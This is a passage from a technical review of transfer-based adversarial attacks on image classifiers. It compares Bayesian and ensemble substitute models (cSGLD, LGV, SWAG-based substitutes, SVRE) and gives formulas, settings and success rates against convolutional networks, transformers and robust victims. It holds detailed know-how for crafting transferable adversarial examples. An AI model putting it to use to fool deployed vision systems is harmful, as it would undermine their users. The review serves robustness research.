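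The attack shuffles the saved sets of weights and uses one per step for 50 steps, each a tenth of the budget. It therefore takes 50 gradient evaluations however many sets there are. The table gives the settings and the I-FGSM success rates against a victim with the substitute's architecture but different weights. (MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.)

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
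| Architecture | PreResNet-110 | ResNet-50 | Two hidden layers of 1,200 units |
| Budget | 4/255 | 4/255 | 0.1 of the pixel range |
| Epochs per cSGLD cycle | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Sets of weights saved per cycle | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sets saved in total | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Total epochs, cSGLD | 300 | 225 | 50 |
| Epochs for one ordinary network | 300 | 130 | 50 |
| Success, cSGLD | 92.74% | 90.77% | 41.49% |
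| Success, 1 ordinary network | 77.59% | 57.79% | 34.53% |
| Success, 2 ordinary networks | 84.75% | 74.25% | 36.44% |
| Success, 5 ordinary networks | 94.81% | 92.81% | 43.12% |
| Success, 15 ordinary networks | 97.83% | 98.28% | 45.22% |
| Ordinary networks needed to match cSGLD | 3.76 | 4.34 | 3.42 |
| Their training computation relative to cSGLD | 3.76 times | 2.51 times | 3.42 times |

On ImageNet, matching cSGLD would take 4.34 separately trained networks, which need 5.92 exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) of training, against 2.36 for cSGLD. The ratio between the two ranges from 2.51 to 3.46 across all the ImageNet attacks tested. The abstract gives a larger saving, from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops, but these results don't support that ratio of 4.8. Separate training still gives better substitutes if the attacker can train enough networks. Gubri and colleagues expect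 this because, under their assumptions, separately trained networks come from exactly the same distribution as the victim.

The paper's most striking results come from attacks that limit the perturbation's total Euclidean length (an ℓ2 budget) instead of the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, cSGLD reached 92.38% under this budget, while fifteen ordinary networks reached only 62.08%. But the ordinary networks had a gradient of practically zero on 59% of the test images, against 3% for cSGLD. The baseline was therefore failing because of vanishing gradients, which have little to do with the diversity of the substitutes. Such gradients were rare on ImageNet for both methods, so the ImageNet results are better evidence.

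cSGLD also helped against other architectures. With ResNet-50 substitutes trained for 135 epochs, it raised success on DenseNet-121 from 23.37% to 61.54%, and on EfficientNet-B0 from 12.59% to 31.11%. With MNASNet, a small network designed for phones, as the substitute, success on the other four architectures changed by only −0.3 to +1.1 points. The method's value thus depends on the substitute's architecture, and a test on ResNet-50 alone would have missed this.

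Most of the ImageNet improvement came from starting new cycles rather than saving more weights within one. On CIFAR-10, both helped. This fits the toy example of shared error, since networks saved in the same cycle have similar weights and probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Bayesian substitutes that transferred worse

If sampling from the posterior were enough, a more faithful sampler should give a better substitute. Gubri and colleagues tested two other Bayesian methods on MNIST. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, here an independent Gaussian for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which they describe as the gold standard for Bayesian networks, draws samples by simulating motion over the loss surface. HMC takes a lot of computation, and they could run it only on their smallest network, which has a single hidden layer of 512 units.

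The table gives I-FGSM success rates against three victims: the small network, a larger one with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, and a convolutional network (CNN). The per-pixel budget is 0.1 and the Euclidean budget is 3.

| Substitute | Small, per-pixel | Large, per-pixel | CNN, per-pixel | Small, Euclidean | Large, Euclidean | CNN, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1 ordinary network | 58.77% | 32.15% | 0.95% | 44.19% | 43.98% | 19.35% |
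| Small, 15 ordinary networks | 68.07% | 38.35% | 1.04% | 53.13% | 52.84% | 27.05% |
| Small, cSGLD | 61.75% | 37.66% | 1.25% | 99.17% | 97.15% | 46.04% |
| Small, variational inference | 1.76% | 1.25% | 0.16% | 5.67% | 4.04% | 0.62% |
| Small, HMC | 1.24% | 0.91% | 0.10% | 2.66% | 2.04% | 0.37% |
| Large, 1 ordinary network | 40.15% | 34.01% | 1.11% | 15.37% | 15.32% | 10.40% |
| Large, 15 ordinary networks | 55.03% | 44.78% | 1.27% | 23.46% | 23.44% | 16.44% |
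| Large, cSGLD | 60.06% | 41.04% | 1.33% | 98.61% | 97.36% | 49.27% |
| Large, variational inference | 4.29% | 3.18% | 0.30% | 17.16% | 15.47% | 4.85% |

HMC did worse than one ordinary network in all six comparisons, and variational inference did worse in ten of twelve. The two exceptions were Euclidean attacks from the large network, where variational inference did better by 1.8 and 0.2 points. The largest gap was between 58.77% for one ordinary network and 1.24% for HMC.

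Vanishing gradients may contribute to the poor transfer, but they can't fully explain it. On the small architecture, the gradient vanished on 86% of test images for HMC and 78% for the ordinary networks, which transferred far better. For variational inference, the figure was 61% for individual networks and 82% when fifteen were averaged. Gubri and colleagues took the code and settings for both methods from Carbone and colleagues, who had argued that gradients cancel out when averaged over the true posterior. In these experiments, however, most of the vanishing happened in individual networks before any averaging.

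A simpler explanation may be that the victims are trained in the ordinary way. cSGLD trains in much the same way, adding noise only in the last epochs of each cycle, whereas HMC can reach quite different weights. Samples that represent the posterior well may therefore not resemble the networks people actually train. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and it covers only two small networks on an easy dataset. Variational inference doesn't always fail, since it did better than separately trained networks on ImageNet.

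A Bayesian method is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for transferability. Fast geometric ensembling, which saves networks during a cyclical schedule and has no Bayesian motivation, beat cSGLD on CIFAR-10 when both had enough training but fell behind it on ImageNet. Snapshot ensembles, which save one network per cycle and add no noise, were among the competitive methods on ImageNet. A Bayesian substitute still has to be shown to transfer better than a few ordinary networks trained with the same computation.

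### LGV: more training at a high learning rate

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, put less weight on approximating the posterior. LGV stands for "large geometric vicinity", and its procedure is short:

1. Start from an ordinary trained network. Theirs was a ResNet-50 whose training had begun at a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 and lowered it over 130 epochs.
2. Train for 10 more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, high enough to push the weights out of the solution they had settled into.
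3. Save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 sets.
4. Shuffle them and run I-FGSM with one set per step, for 50 steps.

Together, the saved networks reach 70.83% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.14% for the original network, because the learning rate is higher than a method aimed at good predictions would use. But they are much better substitutes. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, attack success rose from 45.3% to 95.4% on a separately trained ResNet-50, from 29.6% to 85.5% on ResNet-152, and from 5.3% to 25.3% on Inception v3.

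The idea grew out of an experiment that added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every weight, freshly drawn for each step, which raised success by 1.1 to 20.8 points. Adding noise directly to the input gradient did not help at any level tested. To first order, a weight change e alters the input gradient by Je, where J is the matrix of the gradient's derivatives with respect to the weights. Weight noise therefore disturbs some pixels' gradients much more than others. A pixel whose gradient flips sign after a slight change of weights will move back and forth during the attack, while a pixel with a stable sign keeps moving toward its limit. This may be why weight noise helps and uniform gradient noise doesn't.

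LGV's weights also lie in a flatter region of the training loss. The trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights was 16,258 for the original network, 4,295 on average for the saved networks, and 1,837 for the network made by averaging all the saved weights. That averaged network transfers well on its own. A single saved network didn't give the full gain despite its flatter loss, so flatness alone is not enough.

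The directions in which the weights moved matter too. Gubri and colleagues added the deviations from one LGV run to the averaged weights of another, which had started from a separately trained network. This worked 8.6 points better on average than adding random deviations, but 7.5 points worse than using the second run's own deviations, so some of what LGV finds carries over from one solution to another.

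### Choosing between them

The LGV experiments compare several methods, all using ResNet-50 substitutes, a budget of 4/255 and 50 gradient evaluations per image. The averages below are calculated from the results for eight victims.

| Method | Extra training | Average success on eight victims |
|---|---|---|
| One network | None | 23.1% |
| Random weight noise | None | 31.4% |
| Ghost Networks | None | 33.6% |
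| Average of the LGV weights | 10 epochs | 50.3% |
| LGV | 10 epochs | 70.9% |

Ghost Networks suit an attacker who has no training data. Adding random noise to the weights requires an extra step for ResNets, which rescale their internal values using averages recorded during training. These averages become wrong when the weights change, so Gubri and colleagues had to pass 10% of the training data through the network again for every noisy copy. LGV avoids this step because training updates the averages automatically.

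LGV looks like the better choice than cSGLD when a trained network is already available. The two papers used the same budget and number of steps, and both had a ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-50 among their victims. cSGLD, trained from scratch for 135 epochs, reached 78.7% and 65.1%. LGV reached 95.4% and 83.7% after 140 epochs, 130 of which belonged to the original network. The test images differed, but the single-network baselines were slightly lower in the LGV paper, so an easier test doesn't explain its lead. (In Li, Guo and colleagues' comparison, their Bayesian substitute scored higher than LGV.)

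Adding Ghost Networks to cSGLD raised success by 6 to 11 points on each of five victims, but adding them to LGV lowered the average from 70.9% to 69.0%. Gubri and colleagues suspect that Ghost Networks only crudely approximate the exploration of nearby weights that LGV already does. Random changes to the input seem to help in a different way. When they combined LGV with momentum and random resizing of the image, success on Inception v3, the hardest victim, rose from 25.3% to 45.4%.

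## Li et al.'s Bayesian substitute model

cSGLD and LGV leave the attacker with a fixed collection of saved networks. Li and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments supplied the 27.69% baseline in the first section, fit a probability distribution over the weights instead. Their attack can then draw new networks at every step. They begin by adding Gaussian noise to an ordinary trained network. Next they fine-tune the network so that it tolerates the noise, and finally they use the fine-tuning run to decide how much noise each weight gets.

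### Random weights without fine-tuning

The first version needs only a trained network. If ŵ is its weights, the attacker assumes that the posterior is

$$w \sim N(\hat{w},\ \sigma^2 I)$$

so every weight equals its trained value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At each I-FGSM step, the attacker draws M new sets of noise and averages the gradients of the M noisy networks. As σ shrinks to zero, this turns back into ordinary I-FGSM.

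Nobody knows how the victims' weights are distributed, so Li and colleagues treat all directions away from ŵ as equally important and give every weight the same amount of noise. They also suggest that transfer may improve if the posterior gives the victim's weights a higher probability. This can only apply to victims that share the substitute's architecture.

Li et al. first tried this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 substitute and a budget of 4/255. The best noise level, σ = 0.012, raised FGSM's average success rate by 5.71 points and I-FGSM's by 14.30. Noise of about this size barely harms the network. The original had a test accuracy of 91.68%, and the worst of 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.009 had 90.59%. Ghost Networks, by comparison, reduce the network's accuracy by about 10%.

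### Fine-tuning against the worst weight change

If the attacker has training data, they can adjust ŵ so that its noisy copies classify well. The natural goal is to maximize the average probability that the copies give to the correct labels. Li and colleagues replace this with minimizing the average loss:

$$\min_{\hat{w}}\ \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(x_i,\, y_i,\, \hat{w}+\Delta w_j), \qquad \Delta w_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

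This swap is harmless in training, because a low average loss guarantees a high average probability. But they also make it in the attack, where it can favour the wrong perturbation.

This objective needs M gradients for every training step. To avoid that, Li and colleagues replace the average over random weight changes with the single worst change, restricted to changes whose probability density is above some threshold. The density of an isotropic Gaussian depends only on the length of Δw, so the restriction amounts to a maximum length, λ. If L̄ is the average loss over the training images, the problem becomes

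$$\min_{\hat{w}}\ \max_{\|\Delta w\|_2 \le \lambda}\ \bar{L}(\hat{w}+\Delta w)$$

For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\bar{L}(\hat{w}+\Delta w) \approx \bar{L}(\hat{w}) + \Delta w^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_{\hat{w}}\bar{L}(\hat{w})$$

A vector of limited length has the largest product with g when it points along g, so the worst change is

$$\Delta w^* = \lambda\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

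Substituting this into the expansion gives an inner maximum of L̄(ŵ) + λ‖g‖. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the loss and penalizes a steep loss surface around the weights.

The gradient of this penalized loss is g + HΔw*, where H is the Hessian with respect to the weights. For a ResNet-50, H has about 25 million rows and as many columns, which is far too many numbers to store. But training needs only the product HΔw*, which describes how the gradient changes along Δw*. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

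$$H\Delta w^* \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\nabla\bar{L}(\hat{w}+\gamma\Delta w^*) - \nabla\bar{L}(\hat{w})\right]$$

Li and colleagues set γ to 0.1/‖Δw*‖, so the second gradient always comes from a point 0.1 away from ŵ. Since ‖Δw*‖ equals λ, the whole update direction simplifies to

$$(1-10\lambda)\,\nabla\bar{L}(\hat{w}) + 10\lambda\,\nabla\bar{L}\left(\hat{w}+0.1\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

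In an invented example, a network has two weights, a loss of 5w₁² + 0.5w₂², and current weights (0.1, 1). The loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight, but the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training would move both weights equally. With λ = 1, the second gradient, taken 0.1 further uphill, is (1.707, 1.071). The update direction is −9 times the first gradient plus 10 times the second, or (8.07, 1.71), so fine-tuning mostly changes the first weight, along which the loss curves more sharply.

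Each training step computes two gradients instead of one, so ten epochs of this fine-tuning require about as much computation as twenty ordinary epochs. Li and colleagues describe the time complexity as "just as normal". This is correct about how computation scales with the size of the task, but it leaves out the factor of two.

### An upper bound, not a lower one

Li and colleagues justify using the worst case by stating that its loss "bounds the objective from below", and they repeat this in their follow-up paper. But a maximum bounds an average from above. If three noisy copies have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the worst is 0.7. The correction helps their case, because pushing down an upper bound limits how large the average can be, which pushing down a lower bound would not do.

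The slip may come from a lost minus sign. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that also minimizes a worst-case loss over nearby weights. *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2023) describes it as replacing the expected negative loss with a lower bound or, equivalently, the expected loss with an upper bound. The two methods are closely related, since at λ = 0.1 the first term of Li and colleagues' update disappears, leaving SAM's update with a radius of 0.1.

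Even the corrected bound applies only to weight changes of length at most λ, and the attack makes much longer ones. Gaussian noise typically has length about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. For a ResNet-50, that is about 45 at σ = 0.009 and about 10 at σ = 0.002, the two noise levels that Li and colleagues use after fine-tuning. On ImageNet they set λ to 1, so almost no draw from the posterior falls within the region that the worst case covers.

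The two kinds of change are hard to compare by length alone, because random noise spreads over millions of directions. A random draw of length 45 typically moves only about 0.009 along the gradient, whereas the worst-case change moves a full unit. The min-max objective is therefore best understood as a way to find flat regions of the loss, and whether that protects the network from random noise has to be tested by experiment. It did in the CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.009. Fine-tuning raised the central network's accuracy from 91.68% to 92.65% and that of the worst of 100 copies from 90.59% to 91.91%, narrowing the gap from 1.09 to 0.74 points.

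### SWAG: measuring the spread during training

Giving every weight the same noise ignores that some weights can change much more than others without harming the network. SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, uses training to estimate how much noise each weight should get. The idea is that a constant, fairly high learning rate keeps the weights moving among good solutions, and the spread of their positions approximates the posterior.

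The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a trained network and continue training at a constant learning rate.
2. At regular intervals, update a running average of each weight and a running average of its square.
3. Use the average weights, θ_SWA, as the centre of a Gaussian. The average square minus the square of the average gives each weight's variance. Together, these variances form a diagonal matrix, Σ_diag.
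4. Keep the last K deviations from the running average as the columns of a matrix D. These record which weights move together.

The approximate posterior is

$$w \sim N\left(\theta_{SWA},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{diag} + \tfrac{1}{K-1}DD^{\top}\right)\right)$$

The factor of one half is there because both terms already contain the variance of each weight. To draw a network, one samples two vectors of standard Gaussian noise, z₁ with one entry per weight and z₂ with K entries, and computes

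$$w = \theta_{SWA} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{diag}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D z_2$$

Suppose one weight passes through 0.50, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.50 during training, while another passes through 0.20, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.20, their standard deviations are about 0.042 and 0.021, and they rise and fall together. The diagonal part varies each weight independently, so it may raise one while lowering the other. The D part always moves them together, and mixing the two parts gives the weights a correlation of roughly one half.

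SWAG adds little computation during training, but it has to store K + 2 vectors the size of the network. SWAG-Diagonal, which keeps only the diagonal part of the covariance, stores two. Drawing a ResNet takes more computation because its batch normalization averages need updating after every draw, as in the LGV experiments with noisy weights. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used 10% of the training data for each update.

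### How Li and colleagues use SWAG

Li and colleagues fine-tune with the min-max objective, collect the SWAG averages along the way, and add the isotropic noise back:

$$w \sim N\left(\theta_{SWA},\ \Sigma_{SWAG} + \sigma^2 I\right)$$

Maddox and colleagues' own analysis gives a reason for the extra term. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along random directions because training explores only a small subspace of the possible weights. The isotropic noise adds some variance in every direction.

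In practice, Li and colleagues leave out the matrix D because including it made little difference to the success rate. Each weight gets independent noise with variance αs² + σ², where s is the weight's standard deviation during fine-tuning and α is a scaling factor set to 1.5 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.002, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0124 for a weight with s = 0.01 and 0.0021 for a weight that hardly moved, with s = 0.0005. In the second case, almost all of the noise comes from the isotropic term σ².

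Leaving out D weakens the Bayesian interpretation. Maddox and colleagues showed that the full SWAG covariance matches the shape of the posterior well along its main directions, but they found almost no variance in those directions with SWAG-Diagonal. If the attack works equally well with or without D, how closely the Gaussian fits the posterior probably matters little. The failure of HMC in the previous section also suggests this.

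The main settings were:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Perturbation budget | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| I-FGSM steps, each 1/255 | 20 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning epochs | 10 | 10 |
| Batch size | 128 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate without / with SWAG | 0.001 / 0.05 | 0.001 / 0.05 |
| λ without / with SWAG | 2 / 0.2 | 1 / 1 |
| σ in the attack, fine-tuned without / with SWAG | 0.009 / 0.002 | 0.009 / 0.002 |

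### What each stage added

Li and colleagues ran each version ten times and averaged the success rates over six victim models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, leaving out the substitute's own architecture.

| Substitute | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, I-FGSM | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 30.51% | 43.06% | 27.12% | 27.69% |
| Random weights, no fine-tuning | 36.22% | 57.36% | 40.16% | 51.06% |
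| Random weights after fine-tuning | 47.00% | 78.98% | 56.98% | 81.43% |
| Fine-tuning and SWAG | 50.74% | 83.38% | 62.44% | 91.33% |

Fine-tuning gave I-FGSM its largest gain on both datasets, 21.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 30.4 on ImageNet. The results also support the view that I-FGSM overfits to one network. On a fixed ResNet-50, 50 steps transferred hardly better than one step, but with the final Bayesian substitute they transferred 29 points better. When the networks keep changing, the extra steps cannot overfit to any one of them.

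A posterior over one architecture clearly helped against other architectures, a question the first section left open. Attack success on VGG-19 rose from 39.22% to 66.70% with random weights, to 93.48% after fine-tuning, and to 97.74% with SWAG. On Inception v3, the hardest ImageNet victim for the final method, the same steps raised it from 15.60% to 31.04%, 51.02% and 73.24%.

The last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of SWAG's variances. Between the last two rows, the learning rate also rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the centre changes from the final weights to an average of many, and σ falls from 0.009 to 0.002. On CIFAR-10, λ also falls by a factor of ten. The LGV experiments suggest that these changes matter, since averaging the weights from a similar run more than doubled success without any sampling. Some of the 9.9 points that SWAG appears to add on ImageNet may come from the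 higher learning rate and the averaging.

There is better evidence that the min-max objective helps. Li and colleagues tried nine values of λ from 0 to 2 on ImageNet, where λ = 0 is fine-tuning without the penalty. Attack success rose with λ at first, then fell drastically at large values. At λ = 2, the update is 20 times one gradient minus 19 times another from a point only 0.1 away, so any error in the small difference between them is multiplied by 20. This may be why large values fail, though too strong a penalty could also stop the network from fitting its training data. Too large a σ also lowers success, probably because the noise starts to damage the networks.

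Li et al. also varied how many networks they drew before the attack and found that more networks gave better transfer. They describe the method as resembling an attack on infinitely many networks. Any real attack uses a finite number, all of which lie around a single solution, unlike the networks from different cSGLD cycles.

### Comparison with other attacks

Li and colleagues compared their final version with seven other methods on the same test images. Most of those methods average gradients over altered images or change how the gradient travels back through the network.

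| Method | What it changes | Fine-tunes the substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | No | 43.06% | 27.69% |
| TIM | Shifts the image | No | 44.30% | 34.00% |
| TAIG | Uses integrated gradients | No | 47.69% | 41.41% |
| SIM | Rescales the pixel values | No | 50.77% | 41.69% |
| Admix | Mixes in a little of other images | No | 53.35% | 42.40% |
| LinBP | Makes backpropagation more linear | No | 63.77% | 52.65% |
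| ILA++ | Works on the features of a middle layer | No | 62.60% | 62.89% |
| LGV | Saves weights from further training | Yes | 79.17% | 72.28% |
| Bayesian substitute, final version | Draws weights from a fitted Gaussian | Yes | 83.38% | 91.33% |

LGV is the fairest comparison because it is the only other method in the table that fine-tunes the substitute. The Bayesian substitute outperformed it by 19.05 points on ImageNet and 4.21 on CIFAR-10. Both methods train for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.05, but the Bayesian method adds a min-max objective, which doubles the gradients per training step, and draws new weights from a Gaussian instead of reusing saved ones. On CIFAR-10, the version without SWAG (78.98%) only matched LGV.

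An attacker who can't fine-tune can use the random-weight version, but its 57.36% on CIFAR-10 and 51.06% on ImageNet are below both LinBP and ILA++. Li and colleagues' claim of "superior transferability even without finetuning" holds against I-FGSM but not against the best methods of the time.

### The borrowed cSGLD figures

For cSGLD, Li and colleagues followed the settings of Gubri and colleagues, including the budget of 4/255, and copied the earlier success rates instead of rerunning the attack.

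| Victim | cSGLD (copied) | Bayesian substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 97.1% | 18.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 65.1% | 77.9% | 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.5% | 80.3% | 18.8 |
| MNASNet | 51.8% | 82.2% | 30.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.1% | 61.2% | 30.0 |

Copied figures are risky because the test images and trained victims may differ between papers. For example, the LGV paper reports 83.7% for ResNeXt-50 with the same budget and number of steps, about 6 points above the Bayesian substitute. Yet when Li and colleagues ran both methods themselves, at a budget of 8/255, LGV scored 23 points below the Bayesian substitute on ResNeXt-101, a deeper network from the same family. Either the ranking depends on the budget and the victim, or differences in experimental set-up can outweigh the difference between the methods. The 30-point leads over cSGLD on MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0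 probably hold, but the 12.8-point lead on ResNeXt-50 is less certain.

### One Bayesian ResNet against several architectures

An attacker can also get variety by combining networks with different designs. The simplest methods average the networks' probabilities, raw outputs or losses, then attack the combination as one network. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that the networks' gradients often disagree. On an image they examined, the cosine similarity between the signs of different networks' gradients was extremely low. They argue that plain averaging ignores this disagreement and overfits to the combination.

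Their method, SVRE, adds an inner loop to each attack step. It first computes the gradient g of the whole ensemble at the current image x. It then takes a series of small exploratory steps from x. At each one, it picks a network k at random and corrects that network's gradient at the exploratory point x̃:

$$\tilde{g} = \nabla L_k(\tilde{x}) - \left(\nabla L_k(x) - g\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between network k's gradient and the ensemble's at x, and subtracting it removes most of that network's bias. Suppose two networks have gradients of +3 and −1 for one pixel, so the ensemble's average is +1. At the exploratory point, their gradients are +3.2 and −0.7. Without the correction, the exploratory steps would move the pixel up or down depending on which network was picked. The corrected values are 3.2 − (3 − 1) = 1.2 and −0.7 − (−1 − 1) = 1.3, so both move it up. After the inner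 loop, the attack updates x using the accumulated corrected gradients.

Xiong and colleagues set the number of exploratory steps to four times the number of networks, so four networks require 16 exploratory steps. The algorithm as written then needs 36 gradient evaluations per attack step instead of 4. Storing the repeated gradients reduces this to about 20.

Li and colleagues ran both kinds of ensemble on a ResNet-50, an Inception v3, a MobileNet and an MNASNet, with a budget of 8/255, and tested on the seven victims outside that group. In the text, they compare the ensembles' results with the Bayesian substitute's 91.33% on all ten victims, but the substitute scored 92.21% on those seven. The rows below for a single network, random weights and LGV are averages over the same seven victims, calculated from the paper's other results.

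| Attack | Architectures | Average on seven victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM on one network | 1 | 26.83% |
| Plain ensemble | 4 | 46.58% |
| Random weights, no fine-tuning | 1 | 50.40% |
| SVRE | 4 | 57.52% |
| LGV | 1 | 72.18% |
| Bayesian substitute | 1 | 92.21% |
| Bayesian substitute with plain ensemble | 2 | 93.11% |
| Bayesian substitute with SVRE | 2 | 93.69% |

Putting random noise in the weights of one ResNet-50 worked slightly better than adding three other architectures. Variety among separately designed networks therefore matters less here than one might expect, at least with only four networks and no fine-tuning. The comparison favours the fine-tuned methods because the four ensemble networks were not fine-tuned, though an attacker with training data could fine-tune them too.

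Combining a Bayesian ResNet-50 with a Bayesian MobileNet raised attack success by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. There was little room for improvement on victims such as DenseNet-121, which the single Bayesian ResNet already fooled 98% of the time. Success rose more on the two hardest victims. With SVRE, it went from 85.41% to 88.27% on SENet and from 77.60% to 80.25% on PNASNet.

### Adding other attacks

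The Bayesian method changes only the substitute, so an attacker can combine it with methods that alter the image or the gradient computation. Li and colleagues tried three on ImageNet:

| Added method | On its own | With the Bayesian substitute | Gain over the Bayesian substitute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 42.40% | 92.47% | 1.14 |
| LinBP | 52.65% | 92.06% | 0.73 |
| ILA++ | 62.89% | 94.65% | 3.32 |

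Li et al. emphasize the improvement over each added method, which is about 32 points for ILA++. The last column is more relevant to someone who already has the Bayesian substitute. LinBP lowered success on four of the ten victims, with the largest drop on ResNeXt-101, from 94.16% to 92.50%. Most of its gain came from Inception v3, where success rose from 73.12% to 80.65%. ILA++ helped on every victim and raised success on Inception v3 to 87.65%.

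### Transformers and adversarially trained victims

The ten ImageNet victims are all convolutional networks with ordinary training, as is the substitute. On other kinds of victim, at the same budget of 8/255, the results are much less even:

| Victim | I-FGSM | LGV | Bayesian substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 4.70% | 11.18% | 21.66% |
| DeiT-B (vision transformer) | 5.92% | 20.02% | 43.53% |
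| Swin-B (vision transformer) | 5.18% | 12.14% | 21.84% |
| BEiT (vision transformer) | 3.64% | 11.66% | 29.78% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 11.94% | 18.00% | 25.89% |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 9.48% | 39.06% | 67.05% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 9.26% | 10.56% | 11.02% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 10.68% | 11.50% | 12.02% |

The transformers mislabelled four to eight times as many images as under I-FGSM, but more than half of the attacks failed even on DeiT-B, the most vulnerable of them. Noise in a ResNet's weights evidently captures the differences between convolutional networks much better than the differences between a ResNet and a transformer.

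Among the adversarially trained victims, EfficientNet-B0 rose from 9.48% to 67.05%, while ResNet-50 rose by less than 2 points even though it has the same architecture as the substitute. The victims probably differ because they had different kinds of adversarial training. One of the training methods that Li and colleagues cite for these victims uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and the EfficientNet may have been trained that way. The robust ResNet-50 and DeiT-S come from a study that compared the robustness of convolutional networks and transformers.

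The true gains on the robust victims could also be hard to see because Li and colleagues chose 5,000 images that the ordinary victims classified correctly. A robust ResNet-50 may mislabel some of these images without any attack, which could account for part of its 9% to 11% error rate.

Li et al. also attacked a ResNet-50 protected by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the success rate was 9.74% for I-FGSM, 17.64% for LGV and 29.25% for the Bayesian substitute. None of these attacks used an adversarially trained substitute. Adversarially trained networks are unusually vulnerable to adversarial examples crafted on one another, so testers attacking a robust victim should also try a robust substitute. Fitting a posterior might help there too.

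## Adding random noise to the input as well

The Bayesian substitute model changes the network from step to step, but every sampled network gets the same image. In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues also add random noise to the image. Each attack step averages the gradient over the M × S grid of sampled weights and noise patterns described earlier. By default M = S = 5, so a step takes 25 gradient evaluations and a 50-step attack takes 1,250, compared with 50 for plain I-FGSM.

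They justify the noise partly by arguing that networks preprocess images differently. These differences do affect transfer, but the effect seems small. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made I-FGSM examples on a ResNet-50 and fed them to other networks. Those networks averaged 86.16% accuracy when given the examples directly and 87.79% when each applied its usual resizing and cropping.

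### Plain Gaussian noise

The simplest version adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₑ to every pixel value. The noise only affects the gradient and isn't part of the adversarial example, so it can be larger than the perturbation budget. Without fine-tuning, Li and colleagues set σₑ to 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 13 colour levels, compared with a budget of 8. Wu and colleagues' best noise level for a ResNet-18 was about 15 levels.

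On ImageNet, I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 substitute that has not been fine-tuned fools ten victim models 20.47% of the time on average. Adding random noise to both the weights and the input raises this to 45.09%. Li and colleagues report that this is 17.05 points higher than with weight noise alone, which implies a rate of about 28% for weight noise alone. Without fine-tuning, input noise therefore adds more than weight noise does.

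### Noise fitted to the attack's own path

Adding equal noise to every pixel is crude for the same reason that adding equal noise to every weight is. Li et al. get a better noise distribution from the attack itself, without any training data. They fit a Gaussian to the sequence of perturbations that I-FGSM produces, using the mean and variance of each pixel's perturbation. SWAG does much the same with the weights that a network passes through in training.

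Suppose one pixel's perturbation is 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels over four steps, while another's alternates between 1 and 0. Their standard deviations are 1.12 and 0.5. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues multiply the variance by 100, and therefore the standard deviation by 10, so the two pixels get noise with standard deviations of about 11 and 5 levels. The noise is largest where the attack has moved furthest. This may help because the attack then has to work even if those pixels have quite different values.

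The fitted noise raises the average from 45.09% to 56.39%, still without fine-tuning. (FGSM takes a single step and has no sequence to fit, so it can only use the plain noise.)

### Fine-tuning for a loss that is flat in the input

An attacker with training data can also prepare the substitute for noisy inputs. The earlier fine-tuning method minimizes the loss under the worst small change to the weights. The new one adds a worst small change eᵢ to each training image:

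$$\min_{\hat{w}}\ \max_{\|\Delta w\|_2\le\lambda,\ \|e_i\|_2\le\lambda_e}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i+e_i,\ y_i,\ \hat{w}+\Delta w)$$

To first order, the inner maximum equals

$$\bar{L}(\hat{w}) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\hat{w}}\bar{L}\|_2 + \frac{\lambda_e}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y_i,\hat{w})\|_2$$

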